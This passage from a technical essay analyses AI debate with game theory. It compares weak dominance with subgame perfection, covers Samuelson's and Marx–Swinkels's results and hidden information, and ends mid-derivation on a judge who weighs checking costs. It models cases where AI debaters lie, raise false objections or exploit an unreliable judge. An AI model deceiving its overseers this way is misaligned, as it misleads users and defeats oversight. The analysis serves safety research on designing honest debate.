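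Østerdal's shorter proof does cut branches. It removes a move if no outcome that could follow is better for the player than the value of the current position, and the value after the move is lower. Reporting F1 in the sum game is such a move, because at best Alice gets the win she could have had anyway, and against good play she loses. Østerdal proves that *n* − 1 rounds of this pruning also solve the game.

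The number of rounds of elimination does not measure how hard a debate is. Two rounds solve chess, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. Even to carry out the first round, we have to know which strategies a player could beat and which could beat everything, and this takes at least as much search as backward induction. The strategy table is also much larger than the game tree. In a debate of a hundred one-bit statements where Alice speaks first, she could face about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> different situations. A strategy specifies her choice in every one of them, so the number of rows has more than 10<sup>29</sup> digits, while the number of transcripts has 31. A debater may have a winning strategy but no practical way to find it. This happens with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

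The number of rounds measures how much the players rely on each other's reasoning. In the first round, Alice deletes strategies without assuming anything about Bob's intelligence. In the second, she relies on Bob having done the same. The six-move centipede game takes six rounds when we delete one strategy at a time, and each round depends on the one before. A win-or-lose debate avoids this dependence, but a debate in which the judge awards scores may not. If scores run from 0 to 100 in whole points, there are 101 outcomes, and the theorem guarantees only that the game is solved within a hundred rounds.

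### What a losing debater does

Weak dominance and subgame perfection make different predictions about a debater who can no longer win. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

Take the debate with the false objection again, but remove the fine, so that a failed objection costs Bob the same as conceding.

| | Bob concedes | Bob objects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice would answer well | 1 | 1 |
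| Alice would answer badly | 1 | −1 |

Under subgame perfection, Bob may either concede or object, because Alice will answer well and he loses both ways. Under weak dominance, the first round deletes conceding, because objecting does just as well if Alice answers well and wins if she answers badly. The same round deletes Alice's bad answer, so Bob attacks a claim he knows to be true and Alice refutes him. The judge still reaches the right verdict, but Bob's play is not honest. The order of elimination matters, because if we deleted Alice's bad answer first, Bob's choices would tie and conceding would survive. Østerdal's pruning would also keep the concession, because conceding is worth exactly as much to Bob as his current position.

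In a win-or-lose debate, we can state weak dominance in terms of the opponents a strategy would beat. Let *W*(*b*) be the set of Alice's strategies that Bob's strategy *b* beats. Then *b* weakly dominates *b*′ exactly when

*W*(*b*′) ⊊ *W*(*b*),

meaning that *b* beats everything *b*′ beats and something more. If Bob has a winning strategy, its set contains all of Alice's strategies. If he has none, he keeps every strategy whose set does not fit inside a larger one. He must therefore take any free chance that Alice will make a mistake.

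Eliminating weakly dominated strategies rules out conceding here, but it does not determine which objection Bob raises. Suppose he can choose between a simple false objection and a confusing false one that has a long technical answer. Alice could answer the simple one badly and the confusing one well, or the other way round, so neither objection weakly dominates the other and both survive. If Bob picks the objection that Alice is more likely to answer badly, he has an obvious reason to prefer the confusing one.

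Alice can be in a losing position too. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects the report of 80, whichever step Bob picks. T then earns −1 against all of Bob's plans, while F1 still earns 1 against 21 and 22. F1 therefore weakly dominates T, and the first round of elimination deletes the truthful report. Under subgame perfection, Alice could still report 80, because every report loses. The difference matters if developers plan to use the trained Alice without a debate, because her answer would reach the user without Bob's objection. If the judge rejects only one of the two correct steps, T still wins when Bob picks the other step, and all three reports survive.

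A fine for failed objections changes the prediction for Bob. Any fine, however small, makes conceding better than objecting against an Alice who answers well, so two rounds of elimination end in a concession. But the second round assumes that Bob rules out a bad answer. If he expects one with probability *p*, then with the fine in the earlier table objecting earns him

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2,

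which is more than the −1 for conceding whenever *p* is above one third. To discourage false objections in practice, a designer would have to set the fine according to how often honest debaters fail to answer them. A large fine has its own cost, since it could also discourage a Bob who has found a real error but isn't sure of it.

### Is weak dominance a standard of rationality?

Game theorists call a strategy *admissible* if no other strategy, pure or randomised, weakly dominates it. The usual argument for admissibility is caution, since a strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best choice under some belief that gives every strategy of the opponent a positive probability. If Bob thinks that Alice tells the truth 99.9% of the time and each of the two lies 0.05% of the time, then his only best plan is 12. Brandenburger and colleagues find admissibility appealing because it means that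 a player takes all the opponent's strategies into account. They add that it has a long history in decision theory and gives sharp predictions in many applications.

The objections are to repeating the elimination. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, accepts that avoiding weakly dominated strategies is a basic principle of game theory, but points out that iterated elimination seems to change its assumptions along the way. A player must at first allow for every strategy the opponent has, but later treats some of them as impossible. A player may also have deleted a strategy only because of an opposing strategy that is itself deleted later.

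Samuelson therefore asks what follows if both players avoid weakly dominated strategies and this is common knowledge. In the simplest solutions, each player keeps exactly the strategies that are not weakly dominated, given what the other player might still do. In the sum game, this condition gives a different answer from elimination. If Bob knows that Alice won't lie, all his plans earn −1, so he has no reason to reject any. Alice has to allow for all four plans, so she still reports T. The solution is therefore T with any plan of Bob's, including 21, under which he misses both lies. Samuelson proves that common knowledge of admissibility can fail to single out the dominant strategies even when each player has exactly one, as Alice and Bob do here with T and 12.

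This restores Bob's careless strategy from the discussion of Nash equilibrium. Weak dominance eliminated it because Alice might lie, and that reason no longer applies once Bob is certain that she won't.

In other games, common knowledge of admissibility leads to a contradiction. In one of Samuelson's examples, the first player chooses top or bottom and the second chooses left or right. Top is better than bottom if the second player might choose right, and otherwise they are equally good. The second player chooses right only if the first might choose bottom. If right is possible, the first player chooses top, so the second chooses left. But if the second player is certain to choose left, bottom is as good as top, so the first player might choose it. That makes right possible again, so no pair of predictions is stable.

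Brandenburger and colleagues resolve the conflict by letting a player both include and exclude a possibility. The player has a ranked list of probability distributions instead of a single one. Bob's first hypothesis can be that Alice tells the truth. His second, infinitely less likely but not ruled out, is that she tells one of the two lies, each with probability one half. He compares his plans under the first hypothesis and uses the second only to break ties. All four plans tie if Alice is truthful, so he chooses 12, which does best under the second hypothesis. Bob can be as confident as possible in Alice's honesty and still plan to catch her lies.

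The same kind of belief makes Bob object to a true claim when he is losing. His first hypothesis is that Alice will answer his objection well, in which case objecting and conceding give him the same payoff. His second is that she will answer badly, in which case objecting is better, so he objects. In a win-or-lose debate, a designer who wants Bob to prepare for lies he doesn't expect will also get a Bob who tries false objections he doesn't expect to work.

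Brandenburger and colleagues say that a player *assumes* something if the player considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite. They prove that the strategies surviving *m* + 1 rounds of elimination are those that players can choose if they are rational and assume each other's rationality up to *m* levels deep. Rationality here includes caution, which means ruling nothing out, and the model has to contain every possible belief of this kind. A win-or-lose debate takes one round of elimination, so *m* = 0. Alice's true answer follows from her own caution and does not require her to assume that Bob is rational.

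This independence disappears if Alice again gets a small bonus for reporting 90. If Bob misses the lie, F1 now earns her slightly more than T, so T no longer weakly dominates F1, and the first round deletes none of her reports. It still reduces Bob's plans to 12. In the second round both lies lose, and T is the only report left as long as the bonus is less than 2. The prediction is the same, but Alice now tells the truth only because she assumes that Bob is competent.

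A single condition, that the players assume each other's rationality at every level, could justify any number of rounds, but no players can meet it in the model that Brandenburger and colleagues construct, except in games where one player's choice makes no difference. This is because each level of reasoning requires another step in the ranking of likelihoods, and their players have only finitely many steps. A later paper, *Common assumption of rationality*, found other models that also contain every possible belief but in which players can meet the condition, and proved that they then choose strategies that survive iterated elimination. Ewerhart (2001), in *A Decision-Theoretic Characterization of Iterated Weak Dominance*, derives the same strategies from a different assumption, that players give positive probability to exactly those opposing choices that they can prove to be possible.

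The dispute about infinitely many levels makes little practical difference for a finite debate, because elimination always stops after a finite number of rounds. Samuelson's objection matters more, because the argument that Bob stays vigilant depends on him never becoming certain that Alice is honest.

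## When the two concepts agree and when they differ

Backward induction and elimination of weakly dominated strategies both predict that Alice reports 80 in the sum game. They agree because backward induction on a tree makes the same comparisons as elimination in a table, provided the elimination follows an order fixed in advance (Glazer and Rubinstein, 1996, *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*). The predictions can differ when no single order works in every situation the designer must cover, or when a tie for one player is not a tie for the other.

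### Elimination in a fixed order

In Glazer and Rubinstein's first example, player 1 chooses between two places for an evening out and player 2 chooses which of two friends comes along. Player 2 prefers the same friend in both places. To solve the game as a table, you delete the friend player 2 likes less, then see which place player 1 prefers with the remaining friend. If the game is drawn as a tree, in which player 1 picks the place and player 2 then picks the friend, you follow the same steps, because backward induction settles the last move first. The tree shows you where to begin, while in the table you have to search for a dominated strategy.

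A *guide* adds this missing information to a table by listing comparisons to make, each between strategies of a single player. For a player with five strategies, a guide might compare *x*<sub>1</sub> with *x*<sub>2</sub>, then *x*<sub>3</sub> with *x*<sub>4</sub>, and finally both winners with *x*<sub>5</sub>. A strategy wins a comparison if it does at least as well as the others in the set, whatever remaining strategies the opponents play. The others are then removed from the table. The guide fixes only the order of the comparisons, and the players' preferences determine the winners. A guide *solves* the game if every comparison has a winner and each player ends up with one strategy. Two strategies that always tie count as dominating each other here, so this notion of dominance is slightly looser than weak dominance.

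The sum game has the following guide. Plan 12 again means that Bob checks step 1 after F1 and step 2 after F2.

| Instruction | Player | Strategies compared | Winner | Same decision in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 11, 21 | 11 | reply to F1 |
| 2 | Bob | 12, 22 | 12 | reply to F1 |
| 3 | Bob | 11, 12 | 12 | reply to F2 |
| 4 | Alice | T, F1, F2 | T | report |

Plans 11 and 21 differ only in Bob's reply to F1, so comparing them amounts to comparing those two replies, as backward induction does at the point after F1. The solver has to make this comparison twice in the table, once for each reply Bob might give to F2, but only once in the tree.

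Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the correspondence holds for any table and any guide for it. Reading the guide backwards gives a tree whose first move is the guide's last instruction and whose last move is its first instruction. Players in this tree do not see one another's choices, so backward induction works at a given move only if one option is best whatever the others have chosen. A winner in the guide has to meet the same condition. Whatever the players' preferences, the guide solves the table if and only if backward induction solves the tree, and the outcome is then the same. Letting the players see all earlier moves doesn't change the result, so there is also a game of perfect information with that outcome.

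The theorem assumes that no player is indifferent between two different outcomes. A win-or-lose debate satisfies this if the only outcomes are a win for Alice and a win for Bob, so the theorem covers who wins. It does not cover what Alice reports, because she is indifferent between winning with a report of 80 and winning with a report of 90.

The two concepts can differ when a guide starts with Alice. Her true report, 80, does at least as well as either lie against all of Bob's plans, so the first round of elimination leaves only 80, and Bob's four plans then tie. Read backwards, this guide gives a tree where Bob chooses his plan first and Alice reports second. If Alice sees that Bob has chosen 21, which misses both lies, she wins with any report, so in some subgame perfect equilibria she falsely reports 90. Alice wins under both concepts, but only elimination guarantees that her answer is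 true.

### A rule that needs two orders

Debate is an attempt to build a game whose outcome depends on a fact that the players know and the designer doesn't. Economists say that a game *implements* a rule if, in every possible state of the world, its predicted outcome is the one the rule prescribes. Whether a game implements a rule therefore depends on the solution concept used to predict the outcome. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that elimination with a single guide to the order of elimination for all states implements the same rules as subgame perfection in games of perfect information. For example, a mechanism that Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima designed for iterated elimination uses the same order in every state, so it has a sequential counterpart.

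The equivalence fails if the order can vary from state to state. In an example by Glazer and Motty Perry, player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 chooses left or right, and the result is one of four outcomes.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *a* | *b* |
| Bottom | *c* | *d* |

The players' preferences depend on whether the state is α or β. The designer wants *c* in α and *b* in β, but does not know the state.

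| State | Player 1 ranks | Player 2 ranks | Desired outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | *d*, *b*, *c*, *a* | *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* | *c* |
| β | *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* | *d*, *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* |

In state α, player 1 prefers bottom whatever player 2 does, because *c* is better than *a* and *d* is better than *b*. Player 2 has no dominant choice at first, because right is better against top and left is better against bottom. Once top is eliminated, player 2 chooses left, and the outcome is *c*.

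In state β, elimination has to start with player 2, who prefers right to left in both rows (*b* to *a* and *d* to *c*). After left is eliminated, player 1 prefers *b* to *d* and chooses top, so the outcome is *b*. Elimination therefore implements the designer's rule, but no single guide implements it.

No game of perfect information implements this rule through subgame perfection. Suppose one did. Both players rank *a* last in both states, so a player who can still avoid *a* always will, and removing every ending with *a* changes nothing. Now let player 1 use the equilibrium strategy for β while player 2 uses the one for α.

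- In α, player 1 must not gain by switching to the strategy for β. Both *b* and *d* would be a gain over *c*, so this pair of strategies has to lead to *c*.
- In β, player 2 must not gain by switching to the strategy for α. Both *c* and *d* would be a gain over *b*, so the same pair has to lead to *b*.

One pair of strategies cannot lead to two outcomes, so the game cannot exist. In the table, the corresponding pair is top and left, which leads to *a*. Players who choose without seeing each other's choice could end up at *a*, and this risk deters each of them from acting as if the state were different. In a sequential game of perfect information, the last player able to avoid *a* would avoid it, so the risk no longer deters them.

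A rule that gets the players to reveal the state thus exists if the designer expects them to eliminate dominated strategies in whatever order works, but not if the designer relies on subgame perfection in a game of perfect information.

This gap requires the players to share a preference, here for avoiding *a*. It disappears if their preferences are exactly opposed in every state and no two outcomes tie. Suppose elimination in a table gives the desired outcome in every state. The surviving pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so in a zero-sum game each player gets exactly what that player can guarantee. If player 1 instead chooses a row openly and player 2 replies, player 1 can still guarantee the same payoff with the equilibrium row, and player 2 can still hold player 1 to it with the equilibrium column. The value is therefore the same, and because no two outcomes tie, the outcome is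 the same too. The designer still gets the desired outcome when two opposed debaters speak in turn, although ties between true and false answers remain a problem.

### When the order does not matter

If players delete only strictly dominated strategies in a finite game, the order of deletion does not affect which strategies remain. Apt (2018) derives this from Newman's lemma in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*. By this lemma, a reduction process has only one possible end result if it always stops and if, whenever two different steps are possible, further steps can lead from both to the same result. Strict dominance meets the second condition because a strategy that is worse than another against every opposing strategy is still worse after some opposing strategies are deleted, so a postponed deletion is still available later.

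Weak dominance can disappear during elimination. If one strategy weakly dominates another only because it does better against a single opposing strategy, deleting that opposing strategy leaves the two tied. In the sum game, deleting Bob's dominated plans first leaves T and 12. Deleting Alice's lies first leaves T and all four of Bob's plans, which then tie.

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified a class of games where such differences are harmless. Their condition, *transference of decisionmaker indifference*, is that a player's tie is a tie for everyone. Let *r* and *t* be two strategies of player *i*, and let *s* be any combination of choices by the other players. For every player *j*,

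*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*, *s*) = *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*, *s*) implies *u*<sub>*j*</sub>(*r*, *s*) = *u*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*, *s*).

In games that meet this condition, every order of weak elimination, continued until no dominated strategies remain, ends in the same table, apart from the names of the strategies and the number of duplicates. Duplicates are strategies of one player that give all players the same payoffs against all the remaining strategies of the others. Østerdal also proves that if someone eliminates for *k* rounds in these games but overlooks some dominated strategies, at most *k* more rounds are enough to reach the same result as *k* rounds that each remove every dominated strategy, again apart from duplicates.

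Every two-player zero-sum game meets the condition. If two of Alice's strategies give her the same payoff against some strategy of Bob's, they also give Bob the same payoff, because his is the negative of hers. The argument uses only the payoffs, so it holds whether or not the debaters speak in turn.

The exception for duplicates matters when the aim is honesty, because order independence fixes only the payoffs, which can be the same for honest and dishonest play. In the sum game, Bob's four plans are duplicates once only T is left, so the two orders count as giving the same result although one of them keeps the plan that misses both lies. The same is true of the debate without a fine for false objections, where Bob's concession survives only some orders of elimination. If the judge can check only the first step of the sum, T and F2 are duplicates, so keeping only one copy of each strategy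 might remove the true report and leave the lie.

Games that aren't zero-sum can also meet the condition. In an earlier working paper, McFarland-Marx and Swinkels state that it holds in the table of any generic sequential game, roughly one without coincidental ties between endings. The centipede game is one such game because neither player gets the same payoff at two different endings. Elimination can always work through the tree from the last move to the first and reach the backward induction outcome. If the order makes no difference, every other order must reach it too, so the first player in the centipede game still stops immediately.

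Subgame perfection and iterated weak dominance predict the same payoffs in any finite game of perfect information where, whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, the other is too. Win-or-lose debates have many outcomes between which a player is indifferent, but they meet this condition because the debaters' interests are opposed.

### Debaters with other stakes

Interests can be opposed even if the stakes are unequal, as when a designer pays Alice 10 for a win and Bob only 3. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou prove in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* that every strictly competitive game is a zero-sum game with each player's payoffs multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. This rescaling doesn't create or remove ties, so it doesn't affect elimination.

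The condition can fail when a debater cares about something other than the verdict. Suppose Bob also benefits from false answers, gaining an extra 3 whenever the judge accepts one. Losing to a lie then gives him −1 + 3 = 2, more than the 1 he gets for catching it. To keep the table small, Alice has only one true report and one false report. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob would catch a lie | Bob would let a lie pass |
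|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 80 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Alice reports 90 | −1, 1 | 1, 2 |

For Alice, 80 weakly dominates 90, because the lie does worse if Bob catches it and no better if he doesn't. For Bob, letting a lie pass weakly dominates catching it. The result now depends on the order of elimination:

- If Alice's lie goes first, only 80 is left, and Bob's two plans tie. Every remaining outcome has the true answer.
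- If Bob's plan to catch lies goes first, Alice's two reports tie and both survive, so the game might end with 90.
- If both go in the same round, Alice reports 80, and Bob would have let her lie.

The condition fails in the right-hand column. Alice is indifferent between the reports there, but Bob gets 2 from the lie and −1 from the truth. Backward induction doesn't determine Alice's report, because Bob would let the lie pass and Alice is then indifferent. Deleting every dominated strategy in each round predicts a true answer, but subgame perfection allows either answer.

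Marx and Swinkels also propose *nice weak dominance*, a more cautious rule that works in any order. A player may delete a weakly dominated strategy only if, whenever it ties with the dominating strategy for that player, it also ties for everyone else. Bob may still delete his plan to catch lies, because if Alice reports 80 his two plans give both players the same payoffs. Alice may not delete her lie, because her tie in the right-hand column is not a tie for Bob. Both reports survive, as they do under backward induction. Marx and Swinkels prove that, in every game, ordinary weak elimination cannot leave any result that nice elimination has excluded. A prediction of honesty reached by nice weak dominance is therefore safer than one that depends on a particular order.

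The disagreement in this example depends on an exact tie. If Alice gains slightly from a lie that passes, 80 no longer dominates 90. Bob's plan to catch lies is then the only strategy that can be eliminated first, and Alice reports 90 under both concepts. If she slightly dislikes lying, both concepts predict 80. In most economic applications, this dependence on a tie would be a reason not to worry about the disagreement. Debate is different because its design creates the ties, and the theory does not determine whether a small additional interest would lead Alice to report 80 or 90.

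Such interests can arise without a flaw in the payoffs. Abram Demski, for example, has proposed payoffs for debate that are deliberately not zero-sum. Holland and colleagues show that honest play in debate can coexist with other, undesirable objectives, so even an honest debater who wins may have other stakes.

### Debaters who share an interest in the truth

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models debates in which both debaters want true beliefs but don't like changing their minds. The debaters are people, not AI systems, and there is no judge or winner.

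In the model, two debaters each hold a view on *n* propositions. With three propositions there are eight possible positions, one of which is the truth. The debaters start at random positions, and chance decides who argues next. An argument of the form "*p*, therefore *q*" rules out every position where *p* is true and *q* is false. Debaters who lose their position this way move to the nearest one still available, changing as few beliefs as possible. In the basic version, no argument can rule out the truth. After each turn, the debate continues with a fixed probability. A debater's payoff is

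*u* = *w* · *v* − *d*,

where *v* is the number of true beliefs the debater holds at the end, *d* is the number of times the debater changed a belief, and *w* is the weight placed on truth. For example, gaining two true beliefs at the cost of six changes of mind leaves a debater 1 worse off if *w* is 2.5 and 3 better off if *w* is 4.5.

Each debater follows a fixed rule for choosing premises and conclusions according to who believes them. This gives sixteen strategies, and Handfield and colleagues add *exit*, which ends the debate for both before it starts. They call a strategy *bold* if it argues from one debater's beliefs to a conclusion that the same debater rejects, even if that means refuting the arguer's own position. Bold arguments find the truth quickly but force many changes of mind. *Conservative* strategies also use only one debater's beliefs, but at least one of the two debaters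 is never forced to change their mind. *Compromising* strategies combine both debaters' beliefs and sometimes force a change of mind.

Handfield and colleagues calculated the exact expected payoffs of every pair of strategies in debates of three propositions. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the pure-strategy Nash equilibria were as follows.

| Weight on truth | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | both exit; one exits and the other is conservative |
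| 3.5 | both exit; one is bold and the other compromises |
| 4.5 | both exit; one is bold and the other compromises |
| 9.5 | both exit; both are bold |

At the lowest weight, none of these equilibria involves debate, although both debaters would do better if both used a particular compromising strategy. Neither can rely on the other to use it, because each would gain by switching to conservative arguments. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

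At the middle weights, if one debater is bold, the other benefits and does best by compromising, that is, by choosing arguments less likely to upset their own beliefs. The model treats the two debaters identically, so either could be the bold one. If each expects the other to be bold, both compromise, and that is not an equilibrium. This mismatch cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. An equilibrium where both debaters are bold exists only at the highest weight in the table.

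Both debaters exiting is an equilibrium at every weight because, if one leaves, the other's plan makes no difference. Bob's careless plan was an equilibrium in the sum game for the same reason. Because exit creates ties between strategies, none is strictly dominated, so Handfield and colleagues repeatedly remove weakly dominated strategies instead. These ties meet Marx and Swinkels's condition, since when one debater exits, both keep the beliefs they started with, whatever the other had planned.

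Several equilibria can remain after this. Handfield and colleagues choose among them with an imaginary *epistemic planner*, who steers the debaters to the equilibrium that produces the most true beliefs. With this planner, debaters who care little about truth mostly still refuse to debate, so on average half their beliefs are true. In short debates between people who care a lot about truth, both are bold, which is also the best combination for finding the truth. In longer debates, one of them usually compromises, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

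Giving more weight to truth can make the debaters' beliefs less accurate between the region where debaters refuse to argue and the region where one is bold and the other compromises. Every equilibrium in this middle region involves randomising. A debater randomises only when several strategies are equally good, so each has to choose probabilities that leave the other indifferent. When both care more about truth, each gains more from facing strategies that help them find it, so each must use those strategies less often to keep the other indifferent.

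Mistakes also make debate less attractive. Handfield and colleagues extend the model so that an invalid argument, one that rules out the truth, is sometimes accepted. Once the truth has been ruled out, further arguments can lead the debaters away from it. At substantial error rates, exit dominates every other strategy over much of the range they examined.

These results do not transfer directly to AI debate, where a debater can defend a claim it knows to be false and a judge decides who wins. But they are a reason not to assume that rewarding truth would automatically improve a debate. They also rely on a planner, which Handfield and colleagues call an obvious idealisation. This makes them a best case, since a developer cannot simply pick the equilibrium as the planner does.

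## Simultaneous moves and hidden information

Backward induction works when players can see all earlier moves, but debaters may lack this information. They may have to answer at the same time, or one may know that the other's argument contains an error but not where it is.

### Information sets

An *information set* is a group of points in the game tree that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. A player's strategy must assign one action to the whole group. In the original sum game, Bob has three information sets of one point each, because he sees which report Alice made.

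Now suppose Bob sees only Alice's total, not her two steps. If she reports 90, he knows she lied but cannot tell F1 from F2, so his decision points after these two reports form one information set. Suppose also that he may concede instead of picking a step, and that conceding always loses. The table gives Alice's payoffs against each of Bob's replies to 90.

| Alice's report | Check step 1 | Check step 2 | Concede |
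|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| F2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A subgame must start at a point that forms its own information set, and it can't contain only part of any other information set. No subgame starts after F1 or F2 any more. Apart from the whole game, the only subgame left is the one after T, where Bob loses whatever he does, so subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria. Alice still reports 80 in every equilibrium, since T always wins and Bob could defeat any lie at least some of the time. But Bob may plan to concede whenever he hears 90, a total he knows is false.

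The usual fix is to add beliefs. In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, each player has a strategy and, at each of their information sets, assigns a probability to every point in the set. Every action must be a best choice given these beliefs and the other players' strategies, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule at every information set that play reaches. If Bob believes after 90 that the error is in step 1 with probability *q*, checking step 1 wins with probability *q* and checking step 2 wins with probability 1 − *q*. Conceding never wins, so it is no longer part of any equilibrium.

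*Sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, also restricts beliefs at information sets that play does not reach. These beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when every player makes every possible move with some small probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero. The extra condition has no effect in this game, because *q* is close to 1 if Alice plays F1 by mistake much more often than F2, and close to 0 in the reverse case. Bob can therefore still be certain that any error is in step 1, check that step after every report of 90, and always miss F2.

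Even a careful Bob deters lying less well than before. His best plan against both lies is to check each step half the time, so a lie lowers Alice's payoff by 1 on average, compared with 2 when he could see the steps. She now lies if the bonus for reporting 90 exceeds 1.

### One wrong step in 99

In a longer version of the game, Alice's sum has 99 steps, and if the total is false, exactly one step is wrong. Bob recognises a false total but can't tell which step is wrong, perhaps because finding it would take too much computation. He picks one step for the judge to check. The judge now gives the wrong verdict on any step with probability *e* = 0.05.

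We can model an unreliable judge without a new solution concept by replacing each verdict with its expected payoff. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) does this for a judge that may use randomness. The first debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the second debater's is the probability that the judge does not.

If Alice is honest, the judge checks a correct step and accepts it with probability 1 − *e*. Her expected payoff is

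(1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e* = 0.9.

If she lies, Bob should pick all the steps equally often, since otherwise she could hide the error in a step he rarely picks. He finds the wrong step with probability 1/99, which gives her −(1 − 2*e*) on average. Otherwise the judge looks at a correct step and she gets the same as if she were honest. Her expected payoff is

(98/99)(1 − 2*e*) − (1/99)(1 − 2*e*) = (97/99)(1 − 2*e*) ≈ 0.882.

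Honesty therefore beats lying by

2(1 − 2*e*)/99 ≈ 0.018.

If Bob could find the wrong step, the difference would be 1.8. Every Nash equilibrium of the 99-step game is still honest, but an outside gain of 0.02 from reporting the false total is enough to make Alice lie every time.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* argues that training by self-play is safe because the debater with the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff, but the size of the advantage also matters. Here an honest Alice wins 95% of her debates and a lying one wins 94.1%. We would need about 5,000 debates of each kind for this difference to be twice its standard error. Lying every time is also an ε-equilibrium for any ε above 0.018, meaning that neither debater could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

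Raising the stakes would heavily penalize an honest Alice. If Alice loses *L* instead of 1 when the judge rejects a step, the difference becomes (1 + *L*)(1 − 2*e*)/99, so *L* would have to be 197 to bring it back to 1.8. Because the judge also rejects one correct step in twenty, an honest Alice would then lose 8.9 per debate on average. The repeated halving in the debate about primes is a better solution, but it works only if Bob can tell at each stage which half contains the error.

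### Answering at the same time

Information sets also let us draw simultaneous moves as a tree. We can put Alice's answer first, as long as all the points where Bob might answer belong to one information set. The debates that Kovařík and Carey study begin with simultaneous answers. If we replace the argumentation phase with its value, only the choice of answers is left.

If the speaking order is random and the rules treat both debaters alike, swapping their answers swaps their payoffs. The answering phase is then a symmetric zero-sum game, in which identical answers tie and each debater gets 0 in equilibrium. Suppose there are three lies, the truth T beats each of them by 1, and each lie beats one of the others by *s* ≥ 0, in a cycle. The table gives the payoffs of the debater who chooses the row.

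| | T | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | −1 | 0 | *s* | −*s* |
| L2 | −1 | −*s* | 0 | *s* |
| L3 | −1 | *s* | −*s* | 0 |

Whether the truth dominates the lies depends on *s*:

- If *s* is below 1, T strictly dominates every lie.
- If *s* is exactly 1, as when the judge only names a winner, T weakly dominates every lie. L1 does as well as T against L2, so strict dominance deletes nothing.
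- If *s* is above 1, T dominates none of the lies, and even weak elimination deletes nothing. A debater who expects L2 does best by answering L1.

T is the only equilibrium answer in all three cases. If a debater lied with probability *p*, an opponent who answered T would expect to gain *p*, but neither debater can gain more than 0 in equilibrium. When *s* is above 1, Nash equilibrium therefore predicts honesty, while elimination makes no prediction. Telling the truth still guarantees a debater 0, but it is the best choice only if the debater expects an honest opponent.

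If Bob could see Alice's answer before giving his own, subgame perfection would again predict that both answer T. But if Alice did lie and *s* was above 1, Bob's best reply would be another lie. If she answered L1, he would answer L3, and the winning answer would be false.

Payoffs of this kind don't occur in feature debates. Let *d*(*a*) be the distance of an answer *a* from the interval between the judge's two possible estimates, one for each speaking order. This distance is 0 for answers inside the interval. Averaged over the two speaking orders, the first debater's payoff is

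*d*(*a*<sub>2</sub>) − *d*(*a*<sub>1</sub>).

Kovařík and Carey's printed proof gives half this amount, but their payoff rule gives the full difference, and the conclusion is the same. A debater's answer affects the payoff in the same way whatever the opponent says, so every answer inside the interval strictly dominates every answer outside it. If the two estimates coincide, exactly one answer is strictly dominant, but it is true only if the estimate is correct.

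The result relies on the random speaking order. Suppose the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the true answer is 0.5, and both debaters know who will speak last. If both answers fall inside the interval, the last speaker's payoff is the distance between them, so the last speaker wants to be as far from the opponent as possible. In equilibrium, the last speaker answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability and never gives the true answer. The first speaker can answer 0.5, or randomise over answers in the interval that average 0.5, and loses 0.3 on average.

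### A judge who forms beliefs

So far the judge has been a fixed rule. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model, for example, takes the evidence at face value, as if the debaters had not selected it. A human judge might reason about why a debater chose one argument over another. To model this, we can make the judge a third player who gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a judge has to answer a yes-or-no question and initially gives "yes" a probability of 70%. Alice has to argue for "yes" and Bob for "no". Both know the truth, but the judge can't check anything they say. In one equilibrium, the debaters make the same speeches whatever the truth is, and the judge ignores them and always says "yes". The judge can't learn anything from speeches that don't depend on the truth, and the debaters can't gain by changing speeches that the judge ignores. Game theorists call this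 a *babbling equilibrium*. It is also a sequential equilibrium, because the judge can treat any unexpected speech as a slip that is equally likely whether the answer is yes or no.

No other equilibrium of this debate does better. Whatever rule the judge uses, Alice wants "yes" and Bob wants "no", and each can say the same things whichever answer is true. They therefore play the same zero-sum game in both cases, and since that game has only one value, Alice wins equally often whether she is right or wrong. The verdict is unrelated to the truth, so the judge can't be right more than 70% of the time.

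A debate with fixed sides and opposed payoffs can therefore inform the judge only if something besides the debaters' statements depends on the truth. In the sum game, this is the step the judge checks. If checking doesn't lower the judge's payoff, the judge has no reason to skip it. If it does, a judge who trusts Alice would rather accept her report unchecked, which gives her an opportunity to lie.

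Suppose the judge can't recognise a false report without checking, and Bob always points to the wrong step if there is one. A check costs the judge *c*, a wrong verdict costs 1, and Alice gains an extra *g* if the judge accepts a lie. In one equilibrium, Alice lies with probability *c*, which makes accepting a report exactly as costly to the judge as checking it. The judge checks with probability *κ*, where

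−*κ* + (1 − *κ*)(1 + *g*) = 1, so *κ* = *g*/(2 + *g*).

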